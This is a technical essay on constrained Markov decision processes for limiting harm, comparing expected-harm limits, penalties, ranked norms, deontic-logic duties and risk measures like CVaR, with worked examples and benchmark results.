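The limit does not account for how harm varies between runs. Village 1 might well care whether it suffers one unit for certain or has an even chance of suffering two, but the policies in the table are equally good under the program. The second and third have identical occupancies, so entering the single coin toss into the program and reading the policy back out gives the daily coin toss. The software may determine which of the tied policies the carrier follows. The simplex method stops at a solution with no coin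 toss, whereas an interior-point method typically produces a mixture.

With two days and two villages, the differences are small. If a unit of harm were a death, the same limit would permit both a policy certain to kill one person and a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people.

Benchmarks that score an agent by its average harm have the same gap. In one scenario in *MoralityGym*, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills three others instead, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills the bystander but saves the five. Under the norm against causing harm, a policy's score is its expected number of deaths divided by five. An agent that always flips the switch gets the same score as one that tosses a coin to choose between pushing the bystander and doing nothing, since both average three deaths,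 even though the coin toss leads to all five people dying half the time.

The limit also does not depend on who suffers the harm. In every row of the table, all the harm falls on village 1, only because the road through it yields slightly more reward. The carrier could take the detour on one day and toss a coin between the two roads on the other. This policy would give each village half a unit of expected harm and earn 13.5. The limit allows it, but the carrier has no reason to give up half a unit of reward for it. If road 2 yielded more reward than road 1, all the harm would fall on village 2.

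### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With a threshold of 1, the carrier can achieve the best expected reward without randomising. With a threshold of 0.5, a carrier that never randomises must take the detour on both mornings and earn 8, because every other fixed plan does at least one unit of harm. A carrier that randomises can take road 1 with probability ½ on the first morning and the detour otherwise, then take the detour on the second, for an expected reward of 11. For any threshold $d$ between 0 and 2, the best expected reward is $8+6d$, and a fixed plan can achieve it only when $d$ is 0, 1 or 2.

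The reason is geometric. The occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the occupancies of policies that never randomise. Without a harm limit, one of these corners always achieves the best reward. The limit cuts through the solid, creating new corners where it crosses an edge. A point partway along an edge is a mixture of the two policies at its ends, so a policy at one of the new corners has to randomise.

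The number of constraints limits how much the agent needs to randomise. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. The carrier's program has two flow equations and one harm limit, so at most three occupancies need to be positive. Each morning requires at least one, so the carrier needs to choose randomly between two routes on at most one morning. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to a different objective, with the same bound of one randomised choice.

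*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ limits, some best policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises, even if there are infinitely many states. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the classic treatment of the subject, includes sections on the number of randomisations. Routledge describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as reducing delays and losses while raising throughput. The same mathematics applies when the quantity being limited is harm.

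An agent can also randomise only once, at the start, by drawing a complete plan and following it. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, show that under mild conditions an agent with $J$ limits on undiscounted totals need only draw from $J+1$ plans, none of which randomises. The carrier does this with $J=1$ when it tosses a single coin to choose between taking road 1 twice and taking the detour twice. Expected reward and expected harm are the same whether the agent draws once or at each step, but the spread of harm can differ greatly, as it does between the two coin tosses in the table.

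*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages with a single limit, a kind of round-robin policy is optimal and needs no randomness. A carrier that worked indefinitely under a cap of half a unit of harm a day could alternate between road 1 and the detour instead of choosing between them at random.

A harm limit also makes the right action in one state depend on how likely the agent was to start in another. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this can fail under a limit, using an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which scores 0, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. Only the first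 step counts, and the second measure must average at least zero. If the agent always starts on the left, it must always stay there. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it may move with probability up to one third, and if it starts there half the time, it may always move.

For harm, this means that an agent may treat people in one situation worse because it often faces other situations in which it treats different people well. The people harmed get nothing in return. Anyone who thinks the standard should be met in each situation needs a separate limit for each one.

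A developer who avoids randomising because it is hard to explain faces a harder computational problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether a policy without randomness can meet a set of limits. An efficient method for this would also give efficient methods for a large family of other problems, for which none is known.

The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether a round trip can visit each of $N$ towns exactly once when the towns are joined by one-way roads. The towns are states, the roads are actions, and the agent scores 1 each time it leaves home. Under a policy without randomness, the agent always leaves a given town by the same road, so if it returns home, it does so every $m$ steps for some $m$, visiting no other town twice in between. Its discounted score is then $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. An upper and a lower limit can force the score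 to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, which only a round trip through all $N$ towns achieves. Anyone who could quickly find such a policy within the limits could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

The linear program avoids this difficulty when randomising is allowed. Linear programming gained a strongly polynomial algorithm in November 2026, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic steps needed to find a best policy under expected-harm limits is therefore now bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and limits, regardless of how many digits the probabilities, rewards and harms have. The program still requires finitely many states and actions, and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, rewards and harms. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes approaches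 of this kind as having limited applicability, although constrained processes themselves have uses in finance, power grids and walking robots.

### Three moral principles as linear constraints

In 2021 Svegliato and colleagues used this machinery to build what seems to be the first general framework for imposing moral principles on a Markov decision process. Earlier "ethical governors" check an agent's next action and block it if necessary, but they do not look further ahead. Svegliato and colleagues knew of only one other method that applied explicit moral rules to whole sequences of actions, published by Kasenberg and Scheutz in 2018. That method handles only norms and weighs them numerically against the task, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will comply with them.

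In the new framework, the developer writes an ordinary decision process for the task, then adds a moral principle as a separate constraint on occupancies. Svegliato and colleagues work out three examples, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory.

Divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it, becomes a set $F$ of forbidden states. The agent must not take any action that might lead to one:

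$$P(f\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } f\in F.$$

An action with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a forbidden state is ruled out as firmly as one that is certain to reach it. If every action in an environment carries some risk, no policy would comply.

Ross's prima facie duties become a budget. If $\phi(\delta,s')$ is the penalty for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s'$, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, the constraint is

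$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau,$$

where $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties neglected in $s'$. This is the limit on expected total harm with penalties in the place of harms. It therefore also ignores how the penalties vary between runs and who suffers from the neglect. Ross held that weighing conflicting duties takes judgement in the particular case. Here the developer does the weighing in advance, by fixing the penalties.

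The virtue ethics constraint makes the agent imitate moral exemplars. The developer supplies a set of their recorded journeys, and the agent may take an action in a state only if some exemplar took it there. The program therefore requires the occupancy of every other state-action pair to be zero. The published constraint also caps the occupancy of permitted actions at 1, which is too strict when an agent can return to a state, because the expected number of visits may then exceed 1. A larger cap would avoid this problem. The agent has no representation of why the exemplars acted as they did, and it may combine the first half of one exemplar's journey with the second half of another's.

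Of the three principles, only the duty budget lets the agent choose where to do wrong. The forbidden states and the exemplars only remove actions, so they leave the agent no such choice.

### The price of morality in a driving simulation

Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best policy that satisfies the principle. At the start of the carrier's problem, the difference is $20-14=6$, or 30% of what the carrier could earn without a limit. The difference at the start is arguably the better measure in general, because the linear program doesn't determine what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

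The researchers measured how much the moral constraints reduce performance in simulations of a self-driving car crossing a small city. They also ran a user study with developers. In the simulations, the car must reach its destination as quickly as possible using city streets, county roads and highways, which have speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. After turning onto a road, it observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2), then drives at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above.

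For divine command theory, the forbidden states include driving above the speed limit and, in a stricter version, driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. The duty of careful operation puts a high penalty on both kinds of driving, and a duty of smooth operation adds a low penalty for driving very slowly in light traffic. Cautious exemplars drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Proactive exemplars avoid highways and crowded places such as the school and the college. The table shows the value lost on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best policy with no moral principle.

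| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Above the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duty budget | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duty budget | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duty budget | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
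| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter prohibition, from divine command theory, and the cautious exemplars, from virtue ethics, slow the car by exactly the same amount on every journey. Under both, the car may drive at the speed limit in light traffic but must stay below it in heavy traffic. The ethical theory a developer starts from may matter less than the details they put into it.

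The last row is puzzling because adding the proactive exemplars raised the price on all three journeys and more than quadrupled it on the second. The published definition permits an action if any exemplar took it, so more exemplars should widen the car's choices and could never raise the price. The simulation must have treated the proactive exemplars as adding a requirement to stay off highways and away from crowds, on top of driving cautiously.

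With no tolerance in the duty budget, the car could neglect neither duty and would have to drive like the cautious exemplars, a loss of 21.13% on the first journey. Raising the tolerance in steps of three units then reduces the loss by about 5.1, 4.1 and 4.1 percentage points. As expected in a linear program, the reductions never grow from one step to the next, because an agent can toss a coin between the best policy for a strict limit and the best policy for a loose one. This gives it the average of their rewards for the average of their harms, so the best policy for a limit halfway between must do at least as well.

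These percentages measure lost driving time, not how much danger each principle prevented. With a tolerance of 9, the car loses about half as much time as with a tolerance of 3 on the first two journeys and 78% as much on the third, but it is allowed to neglect its duties three times as much. This neglect is measured in units that depend on penalties the developer chose.

Svegliato and colleagues also describe a journey on which the car has a tolerance of 9. It takes the shortest route and drives carefully on every road except the first. There it drives at the speed limit even in heavy pedestrian traffic, and in light traffic it exceeds the speed limit with some probability. The single budget produces a randomised choice, as the counting argument allows. The pedestrians on the first road bear the extra danger, much as village 1 bears all the harm from the carrier.

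## How a limit differs from a penalty, and what happens when limits conflict

Instead of limiting harm, a designer could charge the agent for it. If each unit of harm costs $\lambda$ points of reward, and $H=\sum_i H_i$ is the total harm in a run, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H].$$

Such an agent does harm whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. A sceptic can argue that a limit is no stricter, because any binding limit on expected harm, meaning one that reduces the reward the agent can get, is equivalent to a penalty of this kind, and the "constraint" is therefore only a trade-off.

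### The Lagrangian argument

Let $V(d)$ be the best expected reward an agent can get while keeping expected harm at or below $d$. Because an agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin, the graph of $V$ against $d$ never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. For a graph of this shape, one can draw a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. If $\lambda^*$ is the slope of that line, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

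$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]\;\le\;V\bigl(\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H]\bigr)\;\le\;V(d)+\lambda^*\bigl(\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H]-d\bigr).$$

Moving the harm term to the left gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]-\lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H]\;\le\;V(d)-\lambda^* d.$$

When the limit binds, the best policy that satisfies it has expected harm $d$ and expected reward $V(d)$, so the two sides are equal for that policy. No policy does better on the penalised objective, so an agent penalised by the multiplier $\lambda^*$ per unit of harm could also choose the limited policy.

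The same result can be described as a game. One player picks a policy to raise the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]+\lambda\bigl(d-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H]\bigr),$$

and the other picks a price $\lambda\ge 0$ to lower it. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) credits this version to Altman.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the multiplier is bounded if some policy does strictly less harm than the limit allows, a requirement called the Slater condition. If such a policy earns $r$ and stays $\xi$ below the limit, substituting these values into the last inequality gives $\lambda^*\le (V(d)-r)/\xi$. With a limit of 1, the carrier can earn at most 14. Taking the detour twice earns 8 and stays one unit below the limit, so the multiplier is at most $(14-8)/1=6$.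 It is exactly 6 because road 1 earns 6 more than the detour and does one unit of harm.

### The carrier at different prices

The sceptic has shown that a suitable price exists, but charging it does not make the carrier obey the limit, as the carrier's earnings per load after the charge show.

| Price per unit of harm | Road 1 | Road 2 | Detour | Best policy over two days | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
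| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Road 1 twice | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Any mixture of road 1 and the detour | Anything from 0 to 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Detour twice | 0 |

If the penalty is below 6, the carrier takes road 1 twice and does double the permitted harm. If it is above 6, the carrier always takes the detour and gives up reward that the limit would have let it earn. At exactly 6, taking road 1 twice, taking the detour twice and taking each route once all score 8, so no penalty makes the carrier prefer to take each route once, as it would under the limit.

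*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy", and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also rejects this belief. If the best policy within the limit has to randomise, as the carrier's does when the limit is half a unit, changing the reward function would not help either, because a randomised policy can at best tie with a deterministic one when only reward counts. *ReLOAD* notes an exception for extreme thresholds. With a limit of zero, for example, any multiplier above 6 makes the carrier take the detour twice, just as the limit does.

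*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the agent's choice of policy to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. But Bob can gain by changing his play unless Alice also plays each move a third of the time. Similarly, several policies may be optimal at the price $\lambda^*$, but the agent needs one for which no other price would lower the Lagrangian.

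Programs that solve constrained problems therefore often adjust the price as they go. After each round of learning they raise it if the policy did too much harm and lower it if the policy had harm to spare:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H]-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1. The carrier takes road 1 twice in every round until the price reaches 6.5, then takes the detour twice, and the price falls to 5.5. After that it switches back and forth for ever. Its harm averages one unit over the rounds, but the policy it holds in any one round is wrong.

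*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding the multiplier to the state and continuing to update it while the agent works. For example, suppose a carrier works indefinitely and may do an average of half a unit of harm a day. The multiplier rises by 0.5 after a day on road 1 and falls by 0.5 after a detour. If it starts at 5.8, the carrier takes road 1 and the multiplier rises to 6.3. The carrier then takes the detour, the multiplier falls back to 5.8, and the cycle repeats. The multiplier is now a running record of how much of the allowance the carrier has used.

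When a carrier may not randomise, there can also be limits for which no price makes the best permitted plan even tie for first. Suppose a client pays a bonus of 3 for sending both loads down road 1, raising that plan's earnings to 23. With a limit of 1, the best fixed plan is still to send one load on each route, which earns 14. The price would have to be below 6 for this plan to beat sending both loads by the detour, but above 9 for it to beat sending both down road 1.

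Training a neural network can run into the same difficulty. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) discusses minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level between 0 and 1. If a penalty on $\sin x$ replaces the limit, any weight below 1 puts the minimum at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is above the permitted level. Any weight above 1 puts it at 0, where $\sin x$ is lower than it needs to be, and a weight of exactly 1 makes both endpoints minima. No weight puts a minimum at the point where $\sin x$ equals the permitted level.

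### When the rewards change

Suppose a load sent down road 1 earns 12 instead of 10. The multiplier rises from 6 to 8, because allowing one more unit of harm would now add 8 points of reward. The limit is still 1, and the carrier still sends one load down road 1 and the other by the detour, for a total reward of 16.

With a penalty of 7 instead of a limit, the carrier stays on the detour when road 1 earns 10. When road 1 earns 12, the carrier takes it twice, and harm to village 1 rises from zero to two units even though the penalty is the same. Under any fixed penalty, a large enough reward will lead the carrier to do any amount of harm, whereas the limit allows at most one unit whatever the reward.

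Part of the objection still holds, because a binding limit implies a rate for trading harm against reward. Raising the carrier's limit from 1 to 1.1 would add 0.6 to its original expected reward. If rewards were money and harms were deaths, refusing to raise the limit would in effect mean turning down a definite sum per life. The multiplier at least makes that sum explicit. It also shows when two limits set by the same authority are inconsistent because one costs far more per life saved than the other.

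Harm below the limit also doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If both roads earned 4.01 points, the carrier would still use its whole allowance, doing a unit of harm to gain a hundredth of a point. A modest penalty would prevent this. The obvious remedy is to use both, with a penalty to discourage pointless harm and a limit to cap the total.

### Stating the level

Ramirez and colleagues add a practical argument for limits. A penalty weight sets how the program trades harm against the task, but the designer usually cares about the resulting level of harm. Finding a weight that produces the right level takes trial and error, and each trial may require training the model again. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding the right weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

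Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the probability at 54% or less, and the other six overshot to 75% or more. With a multiplier that adjusted during training, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid hit the target. Accuracy was then 84%, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

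Ramirez and colleagues are also concerned about accountability. If a company relaxes a stated limit, outsiders can see that it has changed a requirement. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect on the model's behavior but looks like routine tuning. This argument seems right for harm, provided the limit is public and somebody checks it. They accept that a penalty suits a mere preference better than a limit does. They also warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness.

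Svegliato and colleagues tested the two approaches with seven experts in planning and robotics who knew Markov decision processes but not ethics. Each expert did two tasks in random order, both using the simulated car described earlier. The car was never to drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation. In one task the experts enforced these rules by rewriting the reward function, and in the other by defining duties, penalties for neglecting them and a tolerance.

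With the tolerance, every expert produced a policy that was as fast as the rules allowed and had exactly one violation. With the reward function, most of the policies broke the rules or drove too slowly. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the tolerance and 45 with the reward function.

Seven participants can show very little about developers in general. The difference of 21 minutes is 147 minutes across the group, so one person who struggled with the reward function for an extra two and a half hours could account for all of it. The task also favoured the constraint, because "at most once in expectation" is already a limit on an expected total. Someone who penalises every violation equally has the same problem as the carrier, that the penalty is either too low or too high. The errors fit that pattern, since some policies were fast but exceeded the limit and others stayed under it but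 were slow. A requirement phrased as "avoid violations unless they save at least a minute" might have favoured the reward function.

### Absolute prohibitions and impossible limits

An absolute prohibition sets a limit of zero on the probability of an event, such as entering a forbidden state. No policy can bring that probability below zero, so the Slater condition fails and the multiplier has no upper bound. For a carrier with a limit of zero harm, any multiplier of 6 or more is valid.

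In a finite process, a large enough penalty gives the same result as a prohibition, as long as some policy obeys the prohibition. The penalty needed depends on the rewards and on the rarest risks. If a shortcut gains 6 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the penalty for a death has to exceed 6 million points. If the gain doubles, that minimum doubles too, while a prohibition can stay the same.

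A limit and a penalty give different results when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the detour closes and the carrier must deliver both loads. Every policy now does two units of harm, so none meets a limit of 1, and the linear program has no solution. Under a penalty of any size, the carrier takes road 1 twice, because road 1 always earns one point more than road 2. The designer cannot tell from this solution that the situation has changed.

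Discovering that a limit is infeasible is therefore useful. Minimising expected harm, ignoring reward, shows that the lowest achievable value is 2. The designer can then raise the limit, reopen the detour, or let the carrier refuse the job. If a learning program adjusts its own multiplier, a multiplier that never stops growing is a rougher warning. Ramirez and colleagues note that it often means the agent cannot meet the limit.

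Limits can also conflict when each is achievable by itself. Suppose the detour is closed and each village has a limit of half a unit of expected harm. The carrier could satisfy village 1's limit by sending most of the cargo past village 2, or village 2's limit by doing the reverse, but it cannot satisfy both. Together the limits allow one unit of expected harm, and every policy causes two. For finite processes, the theory of linear programming guarantees that whenever limits conflict in this way, some weighted sum of them gives a limit that no policy can satisfy.

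### Ranked limits

A designer can resolve such conflicts in advance by ranking the limits. The program first looks for policies that satisfy the highest-ranked limit, or come as close as possible. It then narrows these to the ones that come closest to satisfying the next limit, and continues down the list. It uses reward only to choose among the policies that remain. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

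| Ranking, with the detour closed | Expected harm to village 1 | Expected harm to village 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village 1's limit first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Village 2's limit first | 1.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

The total harm is the same either way, so the ranking only determines which village bears the extra unit. A school beside the road in one village may justify the ranking, but if nothing distinguishes the villages, the ranking is arbitrary.

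An agent might also learn how to rank its limits. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It has a duty to rescue people who fall into the water and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and sometimes it cannot fulfil both. A "moral judge", which might be a group of stakeholders, tells the robot when it has acted wrongly, and the robot learns from this feedback which duty takes priority. In Dargasz's design, the duty not to push is a constraint that blocks actions, while the duty to rescue is a task the robot has to be trained to do.

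*MoralityGym*, released in February 2026, tests agents against ranked norms in 98 variations on the trolley problem. The agent moves around a grid with trolleys, levers, and human, animal and robot bystanders. It earns reward for reaching a goal, and the benchmark scores its moral conduct separately. Each norm has a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average in which higher-ranked norms get much larger weights. For $k$ norms in order of priority, the weights are

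$$w_k=1,\qquad w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j\Bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that counts as significant. With $\beta=0.01$ and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. With six norms, the first weighs about 21 billion times as much as the last.

These weights come close to a strict ranking, but they still allow trade-offs between norms. If the first of two norms forbids pushing people and the second requires minimising deaths, a large enough gain on the second can outweigh a rise of less than 1 in 200 in the probability of pushing somebody, which a strict ranking would never allow.

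The benchmark uses four rankings. The utility ranking puts minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. The dual-process ranking, named after a theory in moral psychology, puts avoiding direct personal harm to humans, such as pushing someone, above minimising the number of humans harmed. It then treats animals and then robots the same way. The other two rankings add a norm against harm to the agent itself.

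Five kinds of agent took part. One acted at random. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, to maximise task reward alone, and another used PPO with a fixed penalty of 50 per unit of moral cost. The remaining two were constrained learners. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to the policy. Averaging the published scores over the scenarios used for each ranking gives these results:

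| Ranking | Random | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Utility, with harm to the agent | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Dual-process | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Dual-process, with harm to the agent | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The agent with the fixed penalty did best in all 14 combinations of ranking and scenario. This is weaker evidence for penalties over limits than it seems, because both constrained learners had a cost limit of zero, and somebody usually gets hurt in a trolley problem. In the standard version, the trolley kills either five people or one, so no policy could meet the limit. The benchmark would be worth repeating with the limit set at the lowest achievable cost.

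That may not be the whole explanation. A multiplier that keeps rising should push an agent towards the least harmful option, yet PPO-Lagrangian scored below the random agent under every ranking. Training probably failed for some other reason. The constrained learners also came from a different software library and had different settings.

*MoralityGym* acknowledges that strict rankings cannot represent a tragic dilemma, in which two norms conflict and neither is stronger than the other.

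### Duties written in deontic logic

Some duties are hard to express as totals of harm. A home-care robot might have a duty to reach the kitchen without going through a private room. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write such duties in a deontic logic, meaning a logic of obligation and permission. Their agent maximises its ordinary reward subject to a formula such as

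$$P_{\ge 0.85}\bigl(\neg\text{hazard}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{goal}\bigr),$$

which requires that, with probability at least 0.85, the agent avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal.

Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time. In each state, it switches to an action that earns more reward only if that action keeps the probability of success above the threshold. The duty applies the threshold only at the start, but the algorithm applies it in every state from which success is possible, so it can exclude policies that the duty permits. It also excludes randomised policies.

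The procedure stops when no single permitted change would increase the reward, so it can miss a better policy that requires several changes at once. In a process with four states, it found the best policy for both of the duties that Makarova and Abbas tried. In a grid with six states, it stopped before reaching the best policy. Making it sometimes choose at random helped, but with the formula above it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas identified the best policy by exhaustive search, which is easy in a grid that small, so the method is still far from practical use.

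Makarova and Abbas's logic also bears on the sceptic's objection. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever maximises a certain value. Having a duty therefore presupposes a second, hidden reward, and the agent must choose, from the policies that maximise the hidden reward, one that maximises its task reward. The two rewards are again ranked, duty first and task second, with no trade-offs between them. Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some duties no step-by-step reward could serve as the hidden reward. Their method does not yet handle conflicts between duties.

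### Planning under several moral theories

Designers may disagree about which moral theory the limits should come from. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) let an agent plan under several theories at once. Their method always chooses the policy with the least "non-acceptability", whereas Svegliato and colleagues' method may find that no policy is acceptable.

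The idea comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards from each possible outcome. Kolker and colleagues count an outcome against a policy if, according to some theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. Bad luck after a sensible gamble therefore does not count. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability of reaching an outcome that counts against it, summed over the theories. If the theories are ranked, a lower-ranked theory's verdict does not count against a policy that a higher-ranked theory favours.

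The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, his next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, and so an 84% chance of dying before the delivery. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Each death counts as −10, so stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has an expected value of −8.4.

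If total welfare is the only moral theory considered, stealing has a non-acceptability of zero compared with waiting, even if both people die, because stealing was the better choice in advance. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because whenever Hal dies he could reasonably regret not having taken the insulin.

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues divided 200 minutes into ten-minute steps and added the possibilities that Hal gets caught or leaves money for Carla. They also split total welfare into separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's.

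| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steals | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

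A figure above zero shows that the theories conflict, so the designer still gets some of the warning that an infeasible limit would give. Ranking the theories lowers the figure to zero in the second and third rows, but only because the lower-ranked theory's objections no longer count. Carla's risk is the same in the third row as in the first. The fall from 0.237 to 0.147 is also hard to interpret, because the last row both permits compensated theft and moves Carla's welfare down the ranking.

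In another version, Kolker and colleagues reverse the usual roles of reward and harm. The agent minimises non-acceptability while keeping its expected cost within a budget of 18.5, where each step costs one unit. This limit is meant to keep moral considerations from overriding the task, for example by leading an agent to give all of a company's money to charity.

Non-acceptability depends on which other policies are available. Giving Hal a new option can create grounds for regretting an old one, even though the old one has not changed. Whether a policy meets a limit on harm, by contrast, depends only on the harm that policy does. Calculating non-acceptability also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

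## Limiting the chance and size of severe harm

A limit on expected harm treats a small chance of disaster the same as a certainty of minor damage if the averages match. A designer who wants to tell them apart can limit the worst outcomes directly. A chance constraint caps the probability that the total harm in a run, $H$, reaches a level $h$:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(H\ge h)\le\delta.$$

A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead caps the average harm in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

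$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H)=\min_{\nu}\Bigl\{\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\max(H-\nu,0)]}{\alpha}\Bigr\}\le d.$$

Let $\nu$ be the level of harm at which the worst fraction begins. Dividing the expected excess over $\nu$ by $\alpha$ gives the average excess within the worst fraction, and adding $\nu$ gives the average harm there. Any other $\nu$ gives a result at least as large, so the minimum over $\nu$ equals the average harm in the worst fraction.

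### What each limit ignores

A chance constraint doesn't account for how far harm exceeds $h$. Under a cap on the probability of two or more deaths, a 1% chance of two deaths counts the same as a 1% chance of two thousand. A designer can reduce this problem by setting several levels of harm, with a lower permitted probability for each higher level, as regulators do in their criteria for accidents with many deaths.

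The limit also does not restrict further harm once a run has reached $h$. Suppose the carrier works for three days and may do two or more units of harm in at most 10% of runs. Its best policy is to draw a random number on the first morning. In 90% of runs it sends one load down road 1 and two by the detour, earning 18. In the other 10% it sends all three loads down road 1, earning 30. Stopping at two units in those runs would earn only 24 and not help it meet the limit. The carrier therefore does severe harm deliberately in 10% of runs, though the designer may have meant the 10% as an allowance for bad luck.

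CVaR reflects the size of severe harm, but it depends only on the average harm in the worst fraction of runs. Over two days, the carrier could send one load down road 1 and the other by the detour, doing one unit of harm for certain. It could instead take road 1 on both days with probability ¼ and the detour on both days otherwise. CVaR over the worst half of runs is one unit under both policies, but the second does half as much harm on average and does two units of harm a quarter of the time.

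Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) show in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that several policies can share the lowest achievable CVaR but differ in expected cost. They propose minimising CVaR first, then choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that tie. Such an agent starts cautiously and takes more risks once the run can no longer end up among the worst.

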